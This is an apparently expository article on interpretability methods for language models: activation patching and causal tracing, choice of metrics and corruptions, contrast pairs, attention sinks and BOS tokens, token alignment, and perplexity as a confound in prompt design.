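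Readouts don't show whether later layers use the decoded tokens. Lincroft and colleagues note that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list of decoded tokens. Finding out what the model uses requires an intervention.

### Activation patching, step by step

Meng and colleagues' original causal tracing method is a good example because the Eiffel Tower prompt gives a clear result in GPT-2 XL.

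1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and saves the activation at every layer and position. The probability of "Paris" is about 0.93.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors of the tokens in "Eiffel". The probability of "Paris" falls to about 0.1.
3. The researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation with its saved clean version, and lets the remaining layers continue from there.
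4. The researcher scores how much of the original prediction has returned, then moves on to the next activation.

If $M$ is the measure of the prediction, the score is the share of the lost ground that the replacement recovers:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 1 means that patching one activation completely restored the clean prediction, and 0 means that it made no difference. Researchers patch prompts that the model gets right because if "Paris" had a low probability in the clean run too, the denominator would be small and there would be little to restore.

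In this trace, replacements help most at the last token of "Eiffel", around layers 10 to 20 of 48, and at the final "of", from about layer 30 onwards. The effect at "of" is less surprising than it looks in a plot, because the model computes its prediction from the last vector there, and replacing that vector with its clean version necessarily restores the prediction. The layer at which replacements at "of" start to work indicates when the information about the tower has mostly reached the end of the prompt.

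### Probability or logit difference

The score depends on the measure $M$. The following table uses the two probabilities from the GPT-2 XL trace and two invented replacements. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" sum to 1.

| Run | Probability of "Paris" | Logit difference, "Paris" minus "Rome" | Score from probability | Score from logit difference |
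|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.93 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | −2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| One helpful activation restored | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| One opposing activation restored | 0.01 | −4.6 | −0.11 | −0.50 |

The measures roughly agree about the helpful activation. The opposing activation comes from a component that pushes against "Paris" even in the clean run. Its effect is half that of the entire corruption, but the probability barely changes because it was already close to zero. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend logits over probabilities.

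Some later work still uses probabilities. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) scores each attention head, one of the units that work in parallel within an attention sublayer, by how much a patch raises the probability of the expected word. This score is easy to interpret and, unlike a logit difference, requires no rival answer. A logit difference can also rise because the patch lowered the logit for "Rome" without changing the one for "Paris". Reporting the change in each logit separately removes this ambiguity.

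### Noise or another subject

Noise leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so each position in one run corresponds to a position in the other. It also works for any subject, with no need to find a partner. But the noisy vectors are unlike anything the model received in training, and its response to them may not resemble its behaviour on normal text. There is also no obviously correct amount of noise. In GPT-2 XL, restoring some activations improves the prediction at low noise levels but worsens it at high ones.

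The corrupted run can instead use a second ordinary prompt, such as "The Colosseum is located in the city of". Zhang and Nanda recommend this over noise because the model then processes only text of a kind that could appear in its training data. The model should now predict "Rome", which also makes "Rome" a natural alternative answer to use in the logit difference.

Noise and a swap measure different things, though. Heavy noise destroys most of the information the model gets from "Eiffel", including that the text is about a famous landmark in Europe. The Colosseum is also a famous landmark in Europe, so the swap preserves that information and restoring it has no effect. The swap measures only the effect of information that distinguishes the two landmarks. A component that recognises landmarks in general could therefore correctly score high with noise and zero with the swap.

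A swap also requires that both prompts work on the model, that their answers differ (the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre would be a useless pair, since both are in Paris), and that their tokens align. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for instance, excludes pairs whose token counts differ.

Researchers have not settled on a standard replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, point out that Meng and colleagues used noise while Geva and colleagues used zeros. This choice may explain some of the disagreement between such studies.

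### How a contrast pair defines the question

A model runs many processes at once on any sentence. The blog post *how to think about activation patching* gives the examples of recognizing that a text is in English and that a capital letter follows a full stop. Two prompts that differ in a single detail, called a contrast pair, keep most of these processes the same, so patching activations between them mainly shows the effect of that detail.

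| Clean prompt | Changed prompt | Correct answers | What the pair isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of | The Colosseum is located in the city of | Paris, Rome | The subject |
| The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of | The Eiffel Tower is located in the country of | Paris, France | The relation |
| The number of a's in apple is | The number of a's in ada is | 1, 2 | The word |
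| The number of a's in apple is | The number of p's in apple is | 1, 2 | The letter to count |

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) is the source of the counting prompts and also uses a version that changes both the word and the letter. Each change alters the right answer but keeps the sentence structure.

The same activation can give opposite results in the two Eiffel Tower pairs. The activation at "Tower" may well restore "Paris" when the partner is the Colosseum sentence, as it did when Lincroft and colleagues copied it there. Its score is exactly zero at every layer in the pair with "city" and "country". Those two prompts are identical up to "the", and a next-token model's activations can't depend on later words, so the replacement is the same vector as the original. The zero means only that the tower's name doesn't distinguish the two prompts, since the model could hardly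 answer either one without it.

A researcher therefore can't use this pair to find out whether the relation affects how the model processes the subject. That would require a template that puts the relation first, such as "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower is" and the same sentence with "country" in place of "city".

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the changed prompt "essentially defines the task", and applies this to multiple-choice questions. In one set of prompt pairs, the researchers swapped the symbol of the correct option, and in another they swapped its content. This let them study how a model settles on an answer separately from how it finds the matching letter.

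Another way to isolate the relation is to use a prompt with worked examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* starts from a list of opposites, "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →", which the model should continue with "Dirty". The corrupted version, "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →", keeps the last item, but its example pairs are no longer opposites. If patching in a component's activations from uncorrupted runs restores "Dirty", that component probably carries information about the relation, since both prompts contain "Clean".

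Sometimes the prompt also has to restrict the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs "Rome is the capital of" with "Paris is the capital of" and adds an instruction to choose from the same short list of countries. This makes sure the two next tokens differ meaningfully. But the model can now copy the right answer from the prompt, so a patch may reveal how it selects from a list as much as how it recalls a capital.

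### What a patch establishes

When restoring an activation brings back "Paris", that activation affects the prediction for this pair of prompts. A readout can't establish this kind of causal effect. But the result doesn't identify where the information came from. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes patching as a way to find where a signal becomes causally effective, which may be a place that only passes the signal on. Conclusions about where a model stores facts therefore need further evidence.

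*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) emphasises that the direction of the patch also matters. A researcher can put clean activations into the corrupted run, as causal tracing does, or corrupted activations into the clean run. Suppose two attention heads each bring "Paris" to the end of the prompt and either one is enough. Restoring one head in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so both appear important. Damaging one in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still works, so neither appears important. If the model needed both heads, restoring only one would not bring the answer back, and damaging only one would lose it. Patching in both directions can tell these cases apart.

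Testing every activation takes many runs. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 combinations of layer and position, and many more if the researcher patches individual heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the measure $M$ responds to small changes in an activation $a$:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the activation's values in the two runs. The estimate assumes that the rest of the network responds in proportion to this change. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error comes from later layers breaking this assumption. Their correction, which accounts for the response's curvature, reduced the error by up to 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The main error term grows with the square of $\delta$, so the estimate should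 be more accurate for contrast pairs with a small difference than for heavy noise. Researchers who use it still need to confirm the most important activations with real patches.

### Changing what a readout shows

Researchers can test a readout by combining it with an intervention. If a lens decodes an activation as "spider", they can alter the activation only along the direction that the lens associates with that word and see whether the model's answer changes.

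Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, used the logit lens, the tuned lens and other methods to edit activations in four models. They raised the score of a topic such as "coffee" or "San Francisco", converted the result back into an activation, and checked whether the topic appeared when the model continued open-ended prompts. Of these methods, the logit lens generally worked best, but the edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than editing. The experiment shows that the directions can influence the output, but not that the model was using them before the edit.

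Gurnee and colleagues came closer to testing that by swapping a concept the lens had already found for another and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer more often than swaps along the other two lenses' directions. Some advantage was to be expected, since the team derived the Jacobian lens from how activations affect the output.

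Such exchanges are unreliable. *J-Space* reports that replacing one concept with another, such as France with China, produced the answer that fit the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. In another experiment, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When they asked for an author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model answered "Victor Hugo" instead of "García Márquez", but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

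## Prompt length and the text before the question

A researcher can lengthen the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with an introduction, an instruction or worked examples. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the number of tokens, but the extra text may also separate the subject from the blank, supply information, or contain words that the model can copy. Each possible cause needs its own control.

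| What changes | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | "The meeting began at noon. The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" | Several other unrelated sentences with the same number of tokens |
| Distance from subject to blank | "The Eiffel Tower, as the meeting heard at noon, is located in the city of" | The same number of extra tokens, placed before the subject |
| Information | "Gustave Eiffel's tower stands beside the Seine. The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" | A sentence of equal length about something else |
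| Repetition | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Rome. The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" | The same claim in other words ("Rome is home to the Eiffel Tower"), and a sentence that mentions Rome but not the tower |

If the probability of "Paris" falls when the filler comes after the subject but not when it comes before, the subject's distance from the prediction is a more likely cause than the prompt's length. The comparison is imperfect because adding a clause in the middle of a sentence also changes the sentence's grammar. Researchers should measure length with the model's own tokenizer, since two sentences with the same number of words can differ by several tokens.

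### Filler is not neutral

Random tokens are the easiest filler to produce, but they can do damage of their own. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran place names through Llama 2 models and fitted trained probes that read latitude and longitude from the activation at the end of each name. Asking for the coordinates before the name made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. Ten random tokens before the name lowered it noticeably, and so did writing the name in capitals, probably because capitals change how the tokenizer splits it. The models seem to retrieve a place's location whether or not the prompt asks for it, but the text in front can disturb this. (The experiment measured what a trained probe can read, not what the models would have predicted next.)

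Deleting small words to shorten a prompt can also lower accuracy. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) removed common words such as "the" and "and" from MMLU questions, and the accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0 to 36.5 percent. It fell to 40.3 percent even when GPT-4o removed only the words and punctuation it classified as unnecessary to the meaning. The team also found that the preceding text was easier to reconstruct from activations at articles and punctuation marks than from activations at nouns. They infer that models use these tokens to store context. A simpler possible explanation for the lower accuracy is that the models had seen little text without articles in training. Ordinary sentences on an unrelated subject are a better control for length, and using several different ones is better than using one.

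### Why the first token is unusual

In many language models, the first token receives far more attention than its meaning would justify. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the attention heads in three Llama 3.1 models that gave the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at least 80 percent of their attention on average. These made up 46 percent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion.

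Part of the explanation is that a head's attention weights over the available positions must add up to one, even when no earlier word is relevant. If most of the weight falls on a token whose contribution is close to zero, the head leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token, which contributes very little.

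They argue that sinks also stop information from spreading too widely between positions. When they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", the activations at other positions changed much more if they had removed the BOS token. In a contrast pair, swapping one landmark for another may therefore affect more of the network when the prompt has no BOS token.

The content of the first tokens seems to matter much less than their position. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, cites an experiment by Xiao and colleagues (2023) on Llama-2-13B. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 5.40 when the model could attend to the first four tokens and 5,158 when it could not. Replacing those tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

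A model can recognise the first position because attention runs only backwards. The first position can attend only to itself, while every later position receives a mixture of several tokens' vectors. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the MLP sublayers in the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B amplify the first position's unmixed signal into a very long vector that points in almost the same direction whatever the first word is.

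The longest of these vectors contain massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work, under which a model has them if its largest activation exceeds 100 in magnitude and is at least 1,000 times the median. Setting these activations to zero in LLaMA-2-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to almost 9,000, but replacing them with their averages over many texts left it at 5.13. They are therefore essential to this model but carry almost no information about the particular text. Other models depend on them less, and zeroing them in Falcon-2-11B raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28. The first position may dominate an average of activations over a ten-token prompt, so it is worth checking separately.

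### Short prompts with and without a BOS token

Without a BOS token, the first word of the prompt is in the first position. Little is lost if the model turns that position into a sink when the word is "The", as in the Eiffel Tower prompt, but in "Tokyo is the capital of" the first word is the subject. If its position becomes a sink, the vector there may contain little information about Tokyo after the first few layers, and patching it may have a small effect for reasons unrelated to how the model recalls capitals. All templates that begin with the slot, such as "[X] was born in", risk this problem.

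Removing the token affects some models far more than others. Peng and colleagues tested texts of at most 64 tokens, so their results are more relevant to elicitation prompts than most. The table shows the share of attention heads that put more than 30 percent of their attention on the first token, and the average loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

| Model | Heads, with BOS | Heads, without BOS | Loss, with BOS | Loss, without BOS |
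|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 2.44 | 2.39 |

Without a BOS token, the Llama models form a new sink at the first word. From the third layer onwards, Llama-3.1-8B attends to the first position as often as it does with the token. Its loss still rises by 0.13, which means the correct next token's probability is typically about 12 percent lower. Mistral loses its sink but predicts slightly better, so losing a sink isn't always harmful.

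Training probably explains much of the difference. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters in several ways. When every training sequence began with a BOS token, removing it after training eliminated the attention sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In models trained without a fixed BOS token, adding one barely changed the loss, although in one of them it raised the share of heads with a sink at the first position from 50 to 83 percent. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separates the effect of the token from that of its position by swapping the BOS token with the sixteenth token of a text. The BOS token was still a sink in its new position, and the ordinary word that was now first became one too.

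Gemma models are particularly sensitive to a missing beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the text began with a BOS token, and all the Gemma models they tested predicted text worse without it. A researcher who forgets the token could wrongly conclude that one of these models lacks knowledge it actually has.

In TransformerLens, a software library for running models and recording their activations, `prepend_bos` controls whether the beginning-of-sequence token is added. According to the code notes in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, the functions that run the model on a string, list its tokens and find a token's position all accept this argument. If the researcher leaves it out, a default from the model's configuration applies. The simplest way to check for the token is to call `to_str_tokens`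 on the prompt and look at the first entry. Passing the argument explicitly every time helps prevent mismatches, because if one call adds the token and another doesn't, every position is off by one.

Text that already contains a BOS token, as chat-formatted text often does, may end up with two. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a second BOS token raised the loss by only 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B, but it also shifts the positions of the tokens after it. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*, some tokenizers, including Llama's, split the text differently when the token is typed into the string than when they add it themselves.

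### Equal length, different effects

Vera Zúñiga compared ordinary prose and chat markup as prefixes with the same number of tokens. He gave a model two random tokens, took its most probable next token, and repeated this with the latest two tokens each time. Some runs end with the model repeating a single token forever. He measured the share of 96 runs that ended this way, first with no prefix and then with a BOS token, the prose or the markup in front of the two tokens at every step.

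In one model, the share was 95 percent without a prefix, 0.5 percent after a BOS token, 100 percent after nine tokens of prose and zero after nine tokens of markup. Length can't explain these results, since one BOS token and nine tokens of markup both reduced the share to almost nothing, while nine tokens of prose raised it. He also couldn't predict a prefix's effect from its content alone. The same nine-token fragment of a table of contents reduced the share almost to zero in four models and raised it to 98 and 100 percent in two others.

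The experiment is very different from asking a model where a landmark is. This comparison used six small models, and the behaviour it measures mostly disappears when the model sees more of the preceding text. With the last sixteen tokens instead of two, four of the six models had no runs that settled on a single token. The random starting tokens are a smaller concern, because pairs of words from real text gave effects in the same direction after a BOS token. The study shows that two prefixes of equal length can have opposite effects, but not how often this happens with ordinary prompts. This result is a good reason to test a length control separately in each model.

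In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) gave GPT-2 questions together with several documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied the number of documents and the position of the relevant one. He used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the correct token ranked highest and the layer from which it remained highest. The gap between these layers was largest, and accuracy was lowest, when the relevant document was in the middle rather than near the beginning or end.

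Moving one document while keeping the others is a sound control for length, because the prompt contains the same text in a different order. But the gap between the two layers is hard to interpret. Kongmanee calls it refinement, yet the same gap could arise if two tokens had almost equal scores and changed places several times. The measure also requires a correct final answer, and accuracy is lower in the middle, so the averages for different positions may come from different questions. GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about the much longer prompts that current models accept.

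### Matching positions in paired prompts

Length causes a more basic problem in activation patching. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into three tokens but keeps "Space" and "Needle" whole.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | The | E | iff | el | Tower | is | located | in | the | city | of |
| Second prompt | The | Space | Needle | is | located | in | the | city | of | | |

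A program that patches position 5 replaces the activation at "Tower" with the one at "located". At position 9, it replaces the activation at "the" with the one at the final "of", where the model has already formed its prediction of "Seattle". The code runs without an error, and the plot may look plausible.

One solution is to use only pairs with equal token counts. This is simple, but it discards many subjects and may leave an unrepresentative sample, since rare names tend to have more tokens. Another is to align the prompts by role, matching the last tokens of the two landmarks' names and then each later word with its counterpart, though this leaves "E" and "iff" without clear partners. A third is to put filler before the shorter subject so that the prompts line up from the end of the name onwards, but the filler then needs its own control.

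The same difficulty arises when researchers look for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a task. Automatic methods estimate how much each connection matters and usually add up the estimates over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identified two errors this causes. A connection that raises the correct answer's score at one position and lowers it at another can have a total near zero. And a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

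They measured both errors in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They compared the top 1 percent of connections under different ways of combining the estimates. When opposite effects could cancel across positions, 17.1 percent of that list changed. When they used the largest effect at any position instead of the sum, 17.5 percent changed. When they applied a single method to different samples of the data, the lists differed by less than 4 percent.

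One method scores each connection separately at each position. For prompts of different lengths, it uses a schema, an ordered list of roles that all the prompts share. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is "war", and in another prompt it might be "Black Plague". The method adds up the scores within each role and averages the totals over the prompts. A language model can write the schema and assign the tokens to roles.

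The team tested three tasks, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. They judged each circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduced the full model's behaviour with everything outside it disabled. Circuits that distinguished positions reached high faithfulness with far fewer connections. Part of this advantage comes from the counting method, because a circuit that doesn't distinguish positions has to include each connection everywhere in the prompt. Circuits that do distinguish them are still more informative, because they show where in the sentence a component matters.

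The choice of roles affects the result too. For the prompts about wars, researchers gave the first two digits of the starting year one role and the last two another. A language model working only from the text gave all four digits the same role, and the small circuits based on its schema were less faithful. It did better when the researchers also showed it which tokens influenced the answer most. Adding up scores within a role can also bring back the cancellation problem on a smaller scale. The method requires the roles to come in the same order in every prompt, so "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower is" would need separate analyses.

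### When the prompt contains a false answer

A model given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Rome. The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" can recall "Paris" or copy "Rome". *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) used prompts of this kind, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", to study how the two processes interact in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-2 small gave the true answer only about 4 percent of the time.

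Ortu and colleagues concluded that attention contributes more to the outcome than the MLP sublayers, and that a few heads largely determine it. The heads that favour the true answer do so mainly by suppressing the copied word rather than promoting the fact. Multiplying two such heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers to about 50 percent.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work and confirmed most of these findings, but found a flaw in the data. The original team had meant to keep only facts that each model could complete correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 small could do this for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia for 9,137. If a model couldn't produce "Apple" even without the false statement, its copying "Google" doesn't show competition between recall and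 copying. The replication therefore filtered the prompts again for each model.

On the filtered prompts, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 5.0 percent of cases. The team then replaced the repeated sentence with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The share of true answers rose to 49.8 percent, slightly more than the 46 percent they got by strengthening the two heads on the original prompts. Replacing only "Redefine" had much less effect, giving 1.9 percent with "Review" and 6.4 percent with "Assess".

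The false claim was present in both formats, so the original result depended heavily on the repeated wording. But the two percentages come from different sets of facts. For the question format, the team kept only facts that the model could also recall when asked a question, then added new prompts to fill out the set. Those facts may have been easier for GPT-2 small to recall, which would explain part of the increase. Testing both formats on the facts that pass both filters would give a cleaner estimate. The question also changes the distance from the subject to the blank, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of repetition.

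With the two heads strengthened in the question format, the model gave the true answer in 94 percent of the cases where it gave either the true answer or the copied word. In more than 1,300 other cases, it now gave neither. This fits the view that these heads work by suppressing the copied word, because when the model stopped predicting "Google", it often predicted something other than "Apple".

The results carried over only partly to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head in it that strongly favoured copying, while many heads contributed to the true answer. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. The team used the logit lens to choose the heads, so they may have missed more important ones.

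Even in GPT-2 small, strengthening the two heads made the true answer the more common one only for prompts about vehicles, computers and telecommunications. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of those were about who makes a product whose name already contains the answer, such as the "Honda Aviator".

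## How predictable the next token is

Prompts of the same length and format can differ in how predictable the next token is. The Eiffel Tower sentence has few likely next tokens, while "The old man opened the door and saw a" has many. This difference may also show up inside the network, because easy predictions tend to become readable in earlier layers than hard ones. A researcher who compares facts with stories, or famous landmarks with obscure ones, may therefore be measuring predictability instead of the intended difference.

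### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

The surprisal of a token $v$ is $-\log_2 p(v)$, measured in bits. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. Entropy is the average surprisal over the whole next-token distribution, with each token weighted by its probability:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

GPT-2 XL gave "Paris" a probability of about 0.93 after the Eiffel Tower prompt. Suppose that seven other tokens share the rest, with 0.01 each. "Paris" then has a surprisal of 0.10 bits and each of the others 6.64 bits, so

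$$H = 0.93 \times 0.10 + 7 \times 0.01 \times 6.64 \approx 0.56 \text{ bits}$$

If a story prompt has twenty equally likely next tokens, each has a probability of 0.05 and the entropy is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. Most of the 0.56 bits of entropy in the first example come from the seven unlikely tokens, so a researcher who can see only the top few probabilities can't calculate the entropy accurately.

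Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it can be low when a model is confidently wrong. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.93 after "The capital of Australia is", and gives "Canberra" and six other tokens 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.56 bits, but the surprisal of the correct answer, "Canberra", is 6.64 bits.

Perplexity applies the same idea to the words of the prompt itself. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, it is

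$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the prompt as well as if it had given every token a probability of one in twenty. (Without a BOS token, there is no prediction for the first token, so the sum has to start at the second.)

A prompt can have high perplexity and still have a predictable continuation. "Purple kettles govern Tuesday. Purple kettles govern" begins with a very unlikely sentence, but most models will probably continue it with "Tuesday". The sentence about the old man uses ordinary words but could continue in many ways.

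In a short prompt, one rare name can raise the perplexity sharply. If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If one of those tokens is instead part of an obscure name and has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is 4.7. Models also tend to make more errors about obscure subjects, so perplexity and errors will rise together even if the wording doesn't cause the errors. To compare two templates fairly, a researcher has to fill both with the same subjects.

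A single perplexity figure also doesn't show which words caused it. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts, one correct and one incorrect, that should differ only in a few pivotal tokens. It adds up the perplexity differences at those tokens and divides by the total difference between the prompts. If the resulting fraction is small, the correct prompt may have lower perplexity because of words unrelated to the test.

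### Whether familiar wording works better

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed that models do better with wording that appeared often in their training data. Only 9 of their 108 prompts for one task appeared verbatim in the training data for OPT, one of the models they studied, so they used perplexity as a substitute for searching for exact matches.

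"Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation" tested three sizes of OPT and the multilingual model Bloom on word translation, opposites and seven classification tasks, with about 90 to 180 prompts per task. Each prompt's perplexity was calculated without the answer and averaged over 1,000 inputs. Lower perplexity was most strongly linked to higher accuracy in sorting news stories by topic, where the correlation in OPT 175B was −0.77. In this task, changing the prompt from "What is this piece of news regarding?" to "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" raised accuracy from 40.9 to 71.2 percent. For film reviews, however, the same model gave the right label more probability when the prompt's perplexity was higher.

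On average across datasets, the three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the average handwritten prompt by 1.8 points in OPT 175B and 2.3 in Bloom. The differences varied widely between datasets, with Bloom gaining 10 points on one news dataset and losing 12.5 on another.

The translation prompts are the most relevant here because they are unfinished sentences, such as 'The word for "dog" in French is "'. In OPT 175B, the correlations between perplexity and score for these prompts ranged from −0.44 to −0.62, depending on the language and the type of correlation. But the prompts fell into two clusters, and the one with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and better scores. Within that cluster, the correlations were only −0.28 to −0.38. An opening quotation mark also signals that the translation comes next, so part of the benefit probably came from showing where the answer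 goes, not from familiarity.

Later results are mixed. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts that varied in mood, tense, voice, modal verbs and synonyms. They found that perplexity did not generally explain performance, and neither did word frequency, ambiguity or length. With OPT 30B, replacing "might" with "may" in questions such as "Might you find this movie review positive?" raised average accuracy on one set of film reviews from 66 to 82 percent.

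The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both tested OPT at 1.3 and 30 billion parameters, but they shared only one dataset, a set of film reviews, and Gonen and colleagues did not find the expected pattern there either. Leidinger and colleagues made small, controlled changes to their prompts, so perplexity may have varied too little to predict much.

In *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024), paraphrases written to have low perplexity improved results in 10 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Paraphrases written without that constraint nearly always had higher perplexity than the originals, and most of them did worse. But *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found perplexity unreliable for identifying the worst of several fluent paraphrases of a user's request. Llama-2-70B-chat's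 win rate against a GPT-4 reference was 55 percent with the best paraphrase of each request and 9 percent with the worst. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) had somewhat more success with internal activations. In Llama-2-13b-chat, the distance between the activations for the original request and its paraphrases correlated at 0.36 with the loss in performance.

There is also some evidence against familiarity as the explanation. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (2024) compared prompts with 350 billion tokens of web text, used as a proxy for training data, and found that most of the successful paraphrases were no closer to that text than the original prompts were. Across different questions, predictability may be almost unrelated to difficulty. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.07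 between Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy on a mathematics problem and its accuracy on that problem.

Perplexity is a reasonable way to spot an awkward template and is worth reporting alongside results, but it is too unreliable to be the only basis for choosing one. Very familiar wording can even be a drawback for interpretability, because the model may be reproducing a memorised sentence.

### Memorised phrases and facts in GPT-2 XL

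An early causal-tracing experiment on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL used about 40 prompts in three groups to test whether reciting a phrase looks different from recalling a fact. The traces showed the approximate layers at which information from the noised token reached the end of the prompt.

| Group | Examples, with the expected completion after the arrow | Layers where the information reached the last token |
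|---|---|---|
| Memorised strings that are not English | ".co." → "uk"; the digits of pi | About 7–13 |
| English set phrases | "From Wikipedia, the free" → "encyclopedia" | About 15–22 |
| Facts | "The capital city of Wales is called" → "Cardiff" | About 25–35 |

One explanation is that the model builds up the meaning of the words gradually, so a fact about Wales becomes available later than the memorised continuation "uk" after ".co.". The attention weights were weakly consistent with this, since in the later layers the last token attended somewhat more to the noised token in factual prompts than in memorised ones.

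The experimenter raised several doubts. GPT-2 XL was usually more confident about the memorised strings, and confidence is hard to separate from memorisation because repetition in training produces both. The factual prompts also had more words between the subject and the blank, although a few checks found little or no effect of that distance. The noise was about five times as strong as the noise Meng and colleagues used. Noise levels of 0.3 and 1 gave the same averages as the chosen 0.5, but at 0.1 some restorations made the prediction worse and the averages were quite different.

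The experiment supports a difference between these groups, but it used too few prompts to support a general rule about recitation and recall. It also used probabilities, which can hide some effects of a patch. It still shows that a researcher shouldn't average the traces of set phrases and facts together, since the average could describe neither.

### Early guesses and later answers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025, revised March 2026) examines predictability on a much larger scale. The team gave GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They used the tuned lens, the trained readout of intermediate layers, to find the top-ranked token at each layer.

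In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75 percent of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, such as "the". In the final layer, the share was about 33 percent. Later layers replaced almost 80 percent of the frequent tokens predicted in the first layer, and nearly all of the rare ones. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine". The first layer has very little information about the passage, so a common word is the best guess, and later layers replace it as they use more of the context.

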